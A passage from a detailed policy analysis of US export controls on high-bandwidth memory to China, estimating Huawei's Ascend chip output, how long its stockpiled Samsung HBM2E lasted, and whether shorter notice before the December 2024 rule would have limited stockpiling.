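IDC's shipment figures do not include the type of memory these chips used. If the roughly half a million chips from Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon had four to six HBM2E stacks each, they contained 2 million to 3 million stacks in total, close to the 2.6 million that Epoch AI leaves for everyone except Huawei. But some of the chips may have used other kinds of memory, or stacks from outside the 13 million.

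Epoch AI's 80% share for Huawei probably reflects computing power, because Epoch AI uses the same percentage for memory smuggled later and explains there that it was Huawei's share of the AI computing power China produced. Huawei's share of the accelerators IDC counted was only 49%. But with 49% of the memory, Huawei would have had 6.4 million stacks, too few for SemiAnalysis' production figures even if every package had worked.

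Together, losses and other companies' use easily explain the forecast. If Huawei got 80% of the stacks and 75% of its packages worked, its memory would have run out almost exactly at the end of 2025. This close match is weak evidence, because a yield five percentage points higher would have left more than half a million stacks unused.

Companies other than Huawei may also have kept some of the memory in storage. Baidu, for example, could have had stacks left over when Huawei had none, and Huawei could not lawfully have bought them without a US licence. Patel and colleagues treat the 13 million as a single national stock, so their forecast does not allow for this.

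The estimate also depends on when the subtraction starts. Chips that Huawei finished in early 2024 probably contained memory bought in 2023 or before. If the 13 million stacks do not include those older purchases, subtracting all of 2024's production understates the stock. Epoch AI subtracts only production from late 2024 and 2025, which it estimates at 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. At its assumed yield of 80%, those chips used 7.6 million stacks, compared with 9.8 million in the table. Most of the difference comes from the 2024 chips that Epoch AI leaves out.

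### How many Ascends did Huawei make in 2025?

Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ more than threefold. The lowest came from Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department. He told Congress on 12 June that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Tsai and Li had earlier cited a Financial Times report that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. Mizuho forecast a total of 700,000 chips.

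Bloomberg put Huawei's 2025 total at up to 1 million logic dies (*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, carried by Gulf News, September 2025). At four stacks per die, these would require up to 4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

| Source | Ascends in 2025 | Stacks in finished chips | Stacks used at 75% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law (Kessler) | 200,000 | 1.6 million if all were 910Cs | 2.1 million |
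| Tsai and Li (plan) | 400,000 | 2.0 million | 2.7 million |
| Gulf News (plan) | Up to 1 million dies | Up to 4.0 million | Up to 5.3 million |
| TechNode (Mizuho forecast) | 700,000 | 2.8 to 5.6 million | 3.7 to 7.5 million |
| Patel and colleagues (forecast) | 805,000 | 5.8 million | 7.8 million |
| The Decoder (IDC count) | 812,000 | 3.2 to 6.5 million | 4.3 to 8.7 million |

The ranges for Mizuho and IDC run from all 910Bs to all 910Cs, because neither source gives the mix.

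IDC's figure deserves the most weight because it counted shipments after the year had ended. The figure is within 1% of SemiAnalysis' forecast and close to Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000. In December 2025, McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption, calling it double the highest public estimate. He also said SemiAnalysis had forecast only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that looks like its forecast for 2026, when it expected Huawei to depend on Chinese-made HBM.

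The number of 910Cs is much less certain, and it matters more for the stockpile. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had told customers it would have 200,000 to sell by the end of 2025, with about 100,000 more reserved for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. If Huawei made 300,000 910Cs and the rest of IDC's 812,000 chips were 910Bs, the finished chips contained 4.4 million stacks, or 1.4 million fewer than on SemiAnalysis' figures. They also contained about 1.1 million dies, which is only slightly more than Bloomberg's maximum, compared with almost 1.5 million for SemiAnalysis' mix.

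Huawei's revenue is another check on the mix. The company earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Sources cited in a September 2026 Reuters report, carried by The Standard, said a 910C cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026. At that price and about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, 653,000 of them would have brought in $8.3 billion, more than Huawei earned from all its AI chips in 2025.

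Leaving out the 100,000 that Huawei reserved reduces the total to $7 billion. But then the 152,000 910Bs would have sold for only a little over $3,000 each, about a quarter of the price of a 910C, though a 910B has half the hardware. Large customers may have paid less than the quoted price, and Huawei may have received some of the money in 2026. Even so, the revenue figure suggests that Huawei sold fewer 910Cs than SemiAnalysis forecast, and so used less memory.

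### The calculation with 200,000 chips

On Kessler's figure, the memory would have lasted for years. If Huawei made 507,000 910Bs in 2024 and 200,000 910Cs in 2025, got 80% of the 13 million stacks and lost a quarter of its packages, it would have used about 4.8 million stacks by the end of 2025 and had 5.6 million left. At 2.1 million a year, those would have lasted until the middle of 2028.

This result is hard to reconcile with IDC's count, which was four times as high. Kessler may have been describing something narrower than total shipments, which would explain part of the gap. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". If he meant SMIC's manufacturing capacity, the figure excluded the accelerators that Huawei was making from its stored TSMC dies, and those accelerators used memory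 just as quickly.

Six months later, US officials were using a very different number. When they decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China, they took into account estimates that Huawei's capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), which cites Bloomberg. Even 2 million 910Cs would need 16 million stacks before losses, more than China is thought to have bought in total. SMIC might have been able to produce enough logic dies for that many chips, but the stockpile could not have supplied the memory.

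### What remained at the start of 2026

A better estimate uses the IDC count and allows for uncertainty over the mix of chips. At a packaging yield of 75%, Huawei used 5.9 million stacks in 2025 if it made 300,000 910Cs, or 7.8 million if SemiAnalysis' figures are right. For 2024, Tsai and Li give 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs, less than half of SemiAnalysis' total. Huawei would have used 1.1 million stacks that year on their figures, or 2.7 million on SemiAnalysis'. Its total over the two years is therefore between 7 million and 10.5 million.

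If Huawei received 10.4 million stacks, it had at most 3.4 million at the start of 2026 and possibly none. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.8 million is near the top of this range.

The upper end depends on the 13 million figure, which may be too high given Samsung's revenue. If China bought 10 million stacks, Huawei's 80% share would have been 8 million, and Huawei would have had at most 1 million left. Based on SemiAnalysis' output figures, it would have run out in about September 2025.

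Memory that reached Huawei after the controls makes the end date harder to define. Epoch AI thinks smuggled HBM went into some of the 910Cs Huawei made in 2025, which saved enough of the older stock to raise its estimate of 910C production in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000. It calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative and says to treat it as a scenario. At its assumed yield, the extra 150,000 chips would require 1.5 million stacks, more than half of what it thinks would otherwise have been left.

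### Plans and forecasts for 2026

Huawei's plans suggest that it did not expect to run out of memory at the end of 2025. Bloomberg's sources said in September 2025 that the company would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies. These chips account for all of the 1.6 million dies that the sources said Huawei would distribute.

The 910Cs would need 4.8 million stacks before losses and 6.4 million at a 75% yield, nearly double the most that Huawei is likely to have had left. Huawei may have had more memory than outside estimates suggest, or expected to get more. The sources described the plan in terms of dies and yields, so the figure may also have been a target for logic production, and Huawei may not have secured the memory for it. Michael Deng, a Bloomberg analyst, expected the company to keep relying on stockpiled foreign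 HBM. The plan is evidence against SemiAnalysis' date, though not decisive, because it would have been strange to plan to double production of a chip whose memory would run out in three months.

In early 2026 the AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald judged that the stockpile had probably run out. That agrees with SemiAnalysis, but it adds little independent support if Grunewald used the same purchase and production figures.

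By July 2026 the Wall Street Journal's sources expected Huawei to ship about 1.5 million AI chips that year, twice as many as in 2025. The Journal's report, relayed in UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), said that about 750,000 would be Ascend 950s. Epoch AI arrived at the same total by estimating how much memory of each kind was available:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Not HBM |
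| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM2E, including the stock that smuggled memory saved in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The two breakdowns may not agree. Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware both take the 750,000 to be 950PRs alone, and Epoch AI adds 320,000 950DTs. If the Journal's figure instead covers both versions of the 950, the other 750,000 chips are older models. They would need 3 million stacks before losses if all were 910Bs and 6 million if all were 910Cs. Six million is well above Epoch AI's estimate of the remaining stock.

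In SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, and that it could not make even 1 million without more foreign HBM. An output of 1.5 million does not necessarily refute them, because half of those chips are 950PRs, which probably don't use HBM at all. Patel and colleagues had considered slower kinds of memory but dismissed them as unsuitable for leading models.

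By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's output of chips that use HBM falls slightly, from 800,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026. SemiAnalysis was therefore right that memory would limit production of these chips, but it underestimated how many Huawei could still make and did not foresee how Huawei would use other types of memory.

Total output is therefore a poor guide to whether the stockpile has run out. Without any of the 430,000 910Cs, Epoch AI's total for 2026 would fall from 1.5 million chips to 1.07 million, still more than Huawei made in 2025. The drop in computing power would be more noticeable. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, and the 910Cs account for almost two-fifths of that.

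The most recent report on the stock itself is a Bloomberg article of 26 November 2026 about a new HBM design from Huawei. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) summarises it as saying that existing foreign supplies are diminishing, and Sky News Arabia describes the stocks of foreign memory as shrinking. Both summaries rely on the same article, which mentions the stocks only in passing. "Foreign supplies" could also include memory that arrived after the controls, or newer types than the HBM2E that Chinese companies bought in 2024.

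If Bloomberg's description is accurate, some foreign memory remained almost a year after SemiAnalysis expected it to run out. The forecasts may differ partly because they use different definitions of running out. Huawei would have to slow its packaging lines well before it used its last stack, and it could make a small stock last a long time by producing fewer 910Cs. Huawei probably still had a useful quantity of Samsung's HBM2E in January 2026 (about 75% confidence) and had probably used most of that by November (about 70%).

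### Do shortages and higher prices show depletion?

Reuters' September 2026 report described sharp price rises across China's AI chip industry, based on three people familiar with the matter. They attributed the increases to the soaring cost of HBM, which was in short supply worldwide. Huawei had raised the indicated price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan, 20% to 50% above its quotes of two months earlier. Prices for its older chips had risen more slowly:

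| Chip | Start of 2026 | September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | About 90,000 yuan | More than 110,000 yuan | At least 22% |
| 950PR | About 60,000 yuan | More than 80,000 yuan | At least 33% |

The 950PR's price rose faster than the 910C's. If the end of the stockpile were the main cause, the 910C's price should have risen faster, because that chip uses the stored memory. The starting prices are approximate, so the difference may not mean much, but the 950PR probably contains no HBM and still became at least as scarce as the 910C.

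Several other things could explain the increases. The memory shortage was worldwide and not limited to HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that prices of DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, rose as much as 50% in the first quarter. On its third-quarter earnings call, SK hynix said demand for HBM was "overwhelming supply" and some customers were switching to shorter stacks to get more of them from the same capacity. Those customers were short of HBM even though they could buy it legally.

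Demand for Huawei's chips had also grown quickly. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 model, which it had optimised for Ascend chips. By May the resulting demand had raised the price of the 950PR by about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's Eric Xu later said Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports.

Logic dies were scarce as well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that production capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028, and that the shortage of advanced manufacturing was the most serious part. UDN's account of the meeting doesn't mention memory. Liang buys computing power and doesn't make accelerators, so he may not know which component runs short first. But his explanation fits the rise in the 950PR's price better than a shortage of HBM2E does.

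Reuters' sources also said that Chinese chipmakers had relied more on the grey market for HBM since December 2024, typically paying several times what buyers elsewhere paid. A company with plenty of suitable memory would not pay that much. However, Huawei could not use HBM2E in the 950DT, so it would have to look for newer memory even if it still had millions of HBM2E stacks. Cambricon and two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised their prices by similar amounts, which also suggests a problem across the industry rather than the end of one company's stock.

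Chinese factories had done little to replace the imported memory by then. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E to several chip designers, but only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. If the report is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese-made memory in 2026 may be too high. A shortfall would leave the 910C as one of Huawei's few high-bandwidth chips and give the company more reason to use whatever HBM2E it still had.

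The production estimates and Bloomberg's description of shrinking stocks are therefore better evidence of depletion than the prices are. Finding HBM2E from 2025 or later in a 910C made late in 2026 would show that Huawei had found another source, but not that the stockpile was empty.

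## Would less notice have prevented the stockpiling?

Less notice would probably have kept some memory out of China, perhaps several million stacks, but it would not have prevented all of the stockpiling, because Chinese companies began buying heavily before the press reported any plan to restrict HBM. How much a faster rule would have stopped depends mostly on when in 2024 Samsung made its sales, which nobody outside the trade knows.

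Buyers benefited from two delays. For about six months, they could read reports and official hints that a restriction was coming. After the rule was published, Samsung could still ship for another 29 days. Critics tend to attack both delays together, though the reasons for them were different.

### The criticism

On the day the rule came out, Schneider predicted in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, a ChinaTalk discussion with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and Gregory Allen of CSIS, that planes full of HBM would fly to China over the holidays. Allen complained that the US government managed only one update a year, while Chinese customers and their suppliers looked for loopholes all the time. In his analysis for CSIS, he argued that time to stockpile reduces the harm to American sellers and their Chinese customers, but also makes it easier for China to build its own industry. He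 would rather have simple rules that change often than "an exquisitely complex well-defined policy that comes too late".

The critics want different remedies. IFP lists the HBM leak alongside other slow responses, such as the late restriction of Nvidia's H800. It wants a technical team inside the government to forecast which chips will matter, so officials can act before a problem is obvious. Grunewald and Akula, writing in AI Frontiers, put more emphasis on secrecy and want the United States to issue future controls with as little advance notice and signalling as possible. They accept that this would lose some support among allies but think speed matters more.

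### Why officials consulted first

Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who oversaw the design of the bureau's controls, defended consultation in a speech in London the day after the announcement. Kendler (2024) said in *Remarks at the WorldECR Forum* that export controls work only when other makers of the same technology face comparable controls. Otherwise, she argued, a foreign competitor takes the sale, so the target loses nothing and the company that complied loses a customer. She acknowledged that unilateral controls are sometimes necessary and that governments are sometimes slow.

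Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had been making the same argument for a year. Van Gerven's *US Secretary laments lack of support among allies for export curbs* reports that in December 2023 she objected to Japanese and German companies selling components to China for a chipmaking machine that the United States was trying to keep China from obtaining.

This argument is strong for chipmaking equipment, because Japanese and Dutch companies make machines that China needs. It is much weaker for HBM, because the foreign direct product rule applied to both South Korean suppliers without South Korea's permission or any change in its law.

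The United States did have reasons to want South Korea's help. Korean officials are better placed than American ones to examine Samsung's sales, and a surprise restriction on one of South Korea's largest companies would have strained the alliance. TrendForce noted that South Korea depends heavily on the Chinese market. Tsai and Li reported that, after the announcement, the South Korean trade ministry said the two governments had consulted closely. The ministry also described Samsung's Chinese sales as a small part of its HBM revenue. That is hard to reconcile with the 30% that both Reuters' source and Dylan Patel gave, but the ministry was trying to reassure people.

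Consultation also warned buyers. On 10 September 2024 Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran the bureau, publicly urged South Korea's chipmakers to supply HBM to allies instead of China, according to Asia News Network's *US ups pressure on South Korea to join China chip curbs* (2024). Chinese buyers could read his remarks twelve weeks before the rule appeared.

The US government also took time to agree internally. CSIS says the package went through the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, the White House and the intelligence agencies. Its government sources described Commerce as more receptive to exporters' concerns than the others. Allen told Schneider that negotiations among the agencies, industry and foreign governments had produced more than 200 pages that everyone could "agree" to, but had meant a year between updates.

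None of this explains exactly why a package that Reuters expected in August came out in December. The HBM control probably had to wait for harder negotiations over the equipment controls because the bureau put both in the same rule. If so, officials could have restricted the memory months earlier in a separate rule and still consulted Japan and the Netherlands on the rest.

### What were the 29 days for?

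The Bureau of Industry and Security said it staggered the dates to allow time to classify products and prepare. It gave this reason in a passage about chipmaking equipment for certain companies on the Entity List, and the law firm Baker McKenzie connects it to the same group. The bureau gave no separate reason in the rule for delaying the HBM control.

Samsung already knew the bandwidth and area of each of its products, so classifying them should not have taken long. The bureau could also require immediate compliance, as it did for most of that day's Entity List changes, according to Baker McKenzie.

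A better explanation, from Dylan Patel rather than the bureau, is that an immediate ban would have left Samsung with finished memory and no obvious buyer. When the United States blocked some of Nvidia's processors, Nvidia could sell to other customers because chips were scarce. Samsung could not do that with HBM2E, since Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted it. If Samsung really had 7 million stacks to ship that month, the extra time saved it more than $1 billion in sales of the memory that the control was supposed to keep out of China.

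The bureau could have protected ordinary contracts without a general delay. The rule had a clause protecting goods already in transit, and the bureau extended a temporary general licence to HBM until the end of 2026. Baker McKenzie says the bureau created these licences to limit disruption to the supply chains of companies based in the United States and allied countries. Both measures could have worked with a compliance date of 2 December. Only orders that Chinese customers had placed but Samsung had not yet shipped would have been unprotected.

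Companies needed time to work out what they could still sell. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy* reports that South Korea's trade ministry expected them to limit their losses by switching to export methods that the rule allowed, and that it opened a consultation service. But Samsung could have paused its shipments while it took advice.

### Three earlier deadlines

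The published shipment figures allow a rough estimate of what an earlier deadline would have stopped. Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million stacks to direct sales by Samsung, including 7 million in a rush that lasted either a month or a quarter. If 80% of the memory went to Huawei and 75% of packages worked, each million stacks became 75,000 working 910Cs:

*1,000,000 × 0.80 × 0.75 ÷ 8 = 75,000*

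The table applies this to three possible compliance dates, on the assumption that Samsung made all the sales in 2024 and spread those outside the rush evenly over the other months. The last column is a low case with no rush.

| Compliance required from | 7 million shipped in December | 7 million shipped in October to December | No rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | 7.0 million stacks (525,000 910Cs) | 2.3 million (175,000) | 1.0 million (70,000) |
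| 31 July 2024 | 8.6 million (645,000) | 8.0 million (600,000) | 4.8 million (360,000) |
| 1 January 2024 | 11.4 million (855,000) | 11.4 million (855,000) | 11.4 million (855,000) |

**Compliance on 2 December** is the easiest case to judge, because buyers would have bought the same amount in the autumn. Unless somebody told them privately, they learned how long they had only when the bureau published the rule. The effect could be from 70,000 to 525,000 accelerators, depending on the size and timing of the rush. The middle column is more plausible than the first, since Samsung would have needed a very large unsold stock to ship 7 million stacks in December alone.

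If the rush was as large as Patel and colleagues say, a surprise rule at the end of July would have stopped the sale of at least 8 million stacks, whether the rush lasted a month or a quarter. In the first column, a July rule does only slightly better than one on 2 December because few of the sales fall between the two dates, but in the other two columns it does far better. An official who doubted the December figure would therefore have more reason to prefer an early rule to a shorter grace period. It is unknown whether the bureau had a rule ready in July.

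**A rule at the start of 2024** would have covered all 11.4 million stacks, or up to 13 million if the memory from other suppliers and routes also arrived that year. The larger number is equivalent to 975,000 910Cs. Some of the memory went into 910Bs instead, so an early rule would have cut Huawei's production in 2024 as well as its stockpile. But officials would have had to act only about ten weeks after the October 2023 rules, before there was much public evidence of heavy buying. Acting so soon would also have gone against their stated approach. In January 2024, Kendler (2024), in *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific*, told a House subcommittee that the bureau's work was less effective without collaboration among allies.

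### Buyers who needed no leak

All of these numbers are too high if buyers would have stockpiled on suspicion alone, and some clearly did. Yang and colleagues date the increase in orders to early 2024. Buyers could see the risk from public statements. According to CSIS, CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, reportedly began buying equipment for HBM in February, shortly after American commentators had suggested that HBM was a logical next target. In March, when a reporter asked Raimondo whether the United States would broaden its chip controls, she answered, "We look at this every single day" (Fortune, 2024).

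If Chinese companies had been nervous enough to buy twice as much from January to July as the first column assumes, they would have acquired another 2.8 million stacks before a surprise rule at the end of July. The rule would then have stopped 5.8 million stacks instead of 8.6 million, enough for about 435,000 910Cs. The extra buying would therefore have cancelled about a third of the rule's benefit. For a rule in January 2024, the extra buying would have had to happen in 2023, and there is no published count of purchases for that year.

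If the government became known for imposing controls without notice, buyers would also learn to keep larger stocks at all times. Those stocks would tie up money and go out of date, and without a known deadline, buyers would have to guess how much to hold.

With less notice, smugglers might have replaced some of the blocked memory. Huawei might have made fewer 910Cs and more 910Bs, or started work sooner on a chip without HBM. The shipment figures don't show whether any of this would have happened. Samsung's monthly sales by customer wouldn't either, though they would narrow the estimates considerably.

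### Did the stockpile defeat the control or delay it?

The view that the control accomplished little in 2025, its first year, is mostly right. Huawei made about 800,000 accelerators that year, considerably more than in 2024, using memory that the United States had just restricted. IFP thought the company's stocks of components might be enough for around a million 910Cs.

Others, including the sharpest critics of the notice, think the purchases only postponed a shortage. Patel and colleagues concluded that the controls had been effective. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, compared with 300,000 without foreign memory. The 5 million figure depends on their optimistic forecast for SMIC's logic dies, so the real gap is probably much smaller. But they were right that the stockpile would eventually run down because nobody could legally replenish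 it.

The last shipments gave Huawei enough memory for about nine to eleven months of production. Its 80% share of the 7 million stacks was 5.6 million, and it used between 5.9 million and 7.8 million in 2025, allowing for failed packages. Without those shipments, Huawei would have received 4.8 million stacks from the rest of the 13 million, used 1.1 million to 2.7 million of them in 2024, and run out between April and August 2025. If only 2.3 million stacks arrived after the announcement, the late deadline gave Huawei three or four extra months.

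The stock was also all or nearly all HBM2E, which suits the 910C but not Huawei's newer designs. Huawei had probably used most of its share by the end of 2025, almost a year before Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. If the purchases were meant to last until China could supply its own HBM, they seem to have been too small.

A fall in South Korea's chip exports to China is weaker evidence that the control worked. Mobile World Live (2025) relayed a report that these exports had dropped 31.8% in February 2025 from a year earlier, to nearly $4 billion, and that the HBM restrictions were responsible. The drop was almost $1.9 billion, but if China was buying about 0.4 million HBM stacks a month in early 2024, they were worth less than $100 million a month. HBM could then explain only about a twentieth of the fall.

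The notice delayed Huawei's memory shortage by up to a year and gave China extra accelerators that the United States cannot take back. A 910C made in 2025 keeps working after the memory stockpile runs out. If the December shipments supplied memory for 525,000 of them, China has that additional computing power for as long as the chips last, whatever happens to Huawei's output afterwards.

### Chipmaking tools and the futility argument

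Chinese companies had already stockpiled chipmaking equipment. Dylan Patel told Schneider that China's share of sales at the major equipment makers rose from around 30% to as much as 49% at some companies after the October 2022 controls. Allen estimated that Chinese buyers had acquired three to five years' worth of equipment, faster than they could install it. Both the stockpiling and the advance signalling of controls look like general patterns. In October 2023, Reuters' *Exclusive-US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China* reported an official's description of that year's chip rules before their release.

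Secrecy would have done less to stop Chinese companies from stockpiling tools, however. According to Patel, the surge began after the United States published its rules, when Chinese companies realised that they could still get most of what they needed. They could infer from an incomplete control, as clearly as from any leak, that another would follow. Patel and colleagues add that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American controls six months late or not at all, and that Japanese suppliers were happy to sell in the meantime. When the United States moved before those allies were ready, their companies got the business, as Kendler had feared. The United States could, by contrast, have closed every legal source of HBM at once.

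Chipmaking tools also stay useful longer than stockpiled memory, since a machine can produce chips for years while each stack goes into a single accelerator. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. If CXMT overcomes its production problems, the equipment that China bought early may matter more than the Samsung stacks.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that controls on hardware are unreliable because Chinese companies have many ways around them. They stockpile when they expect a restriction, buy from smugglers or through subsidiaries, and rent restricted chips from cloud companies. They also get more out of the chips they can buy. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model at the time, on Nvidia's H20, which the United States still allowed. The company used a design that runs only part of the model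 for each token, stored numbers with fewer bits, and divided the model across many chips. Gupta and colleagues propose that the government define the harmful uses it cares about, then train models on restricted hardware to learn what China could achieve.

IFP draws the opposite lesson from the same failures. It thinks Chinese developers would have advanced much faster with full access to American chips, and it quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," not money. To counter stockpiling, IFP recommends forecasting better and updating the rules sooner.

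On HBM, IFP has the stronger argument. A company that anticipates controls can stockpile only what a supplier has made and will sell, and only in the generation then available. Better software gets more out of a fixed number of accelerators, but building more still requires memory. The H20 is also an odd example of why hardware doesn't matter. Gupta and colleagues point out that it has 96 GB of memory, more than the usual H100, and that plenty of memory can matter more than fast processing for training large models.
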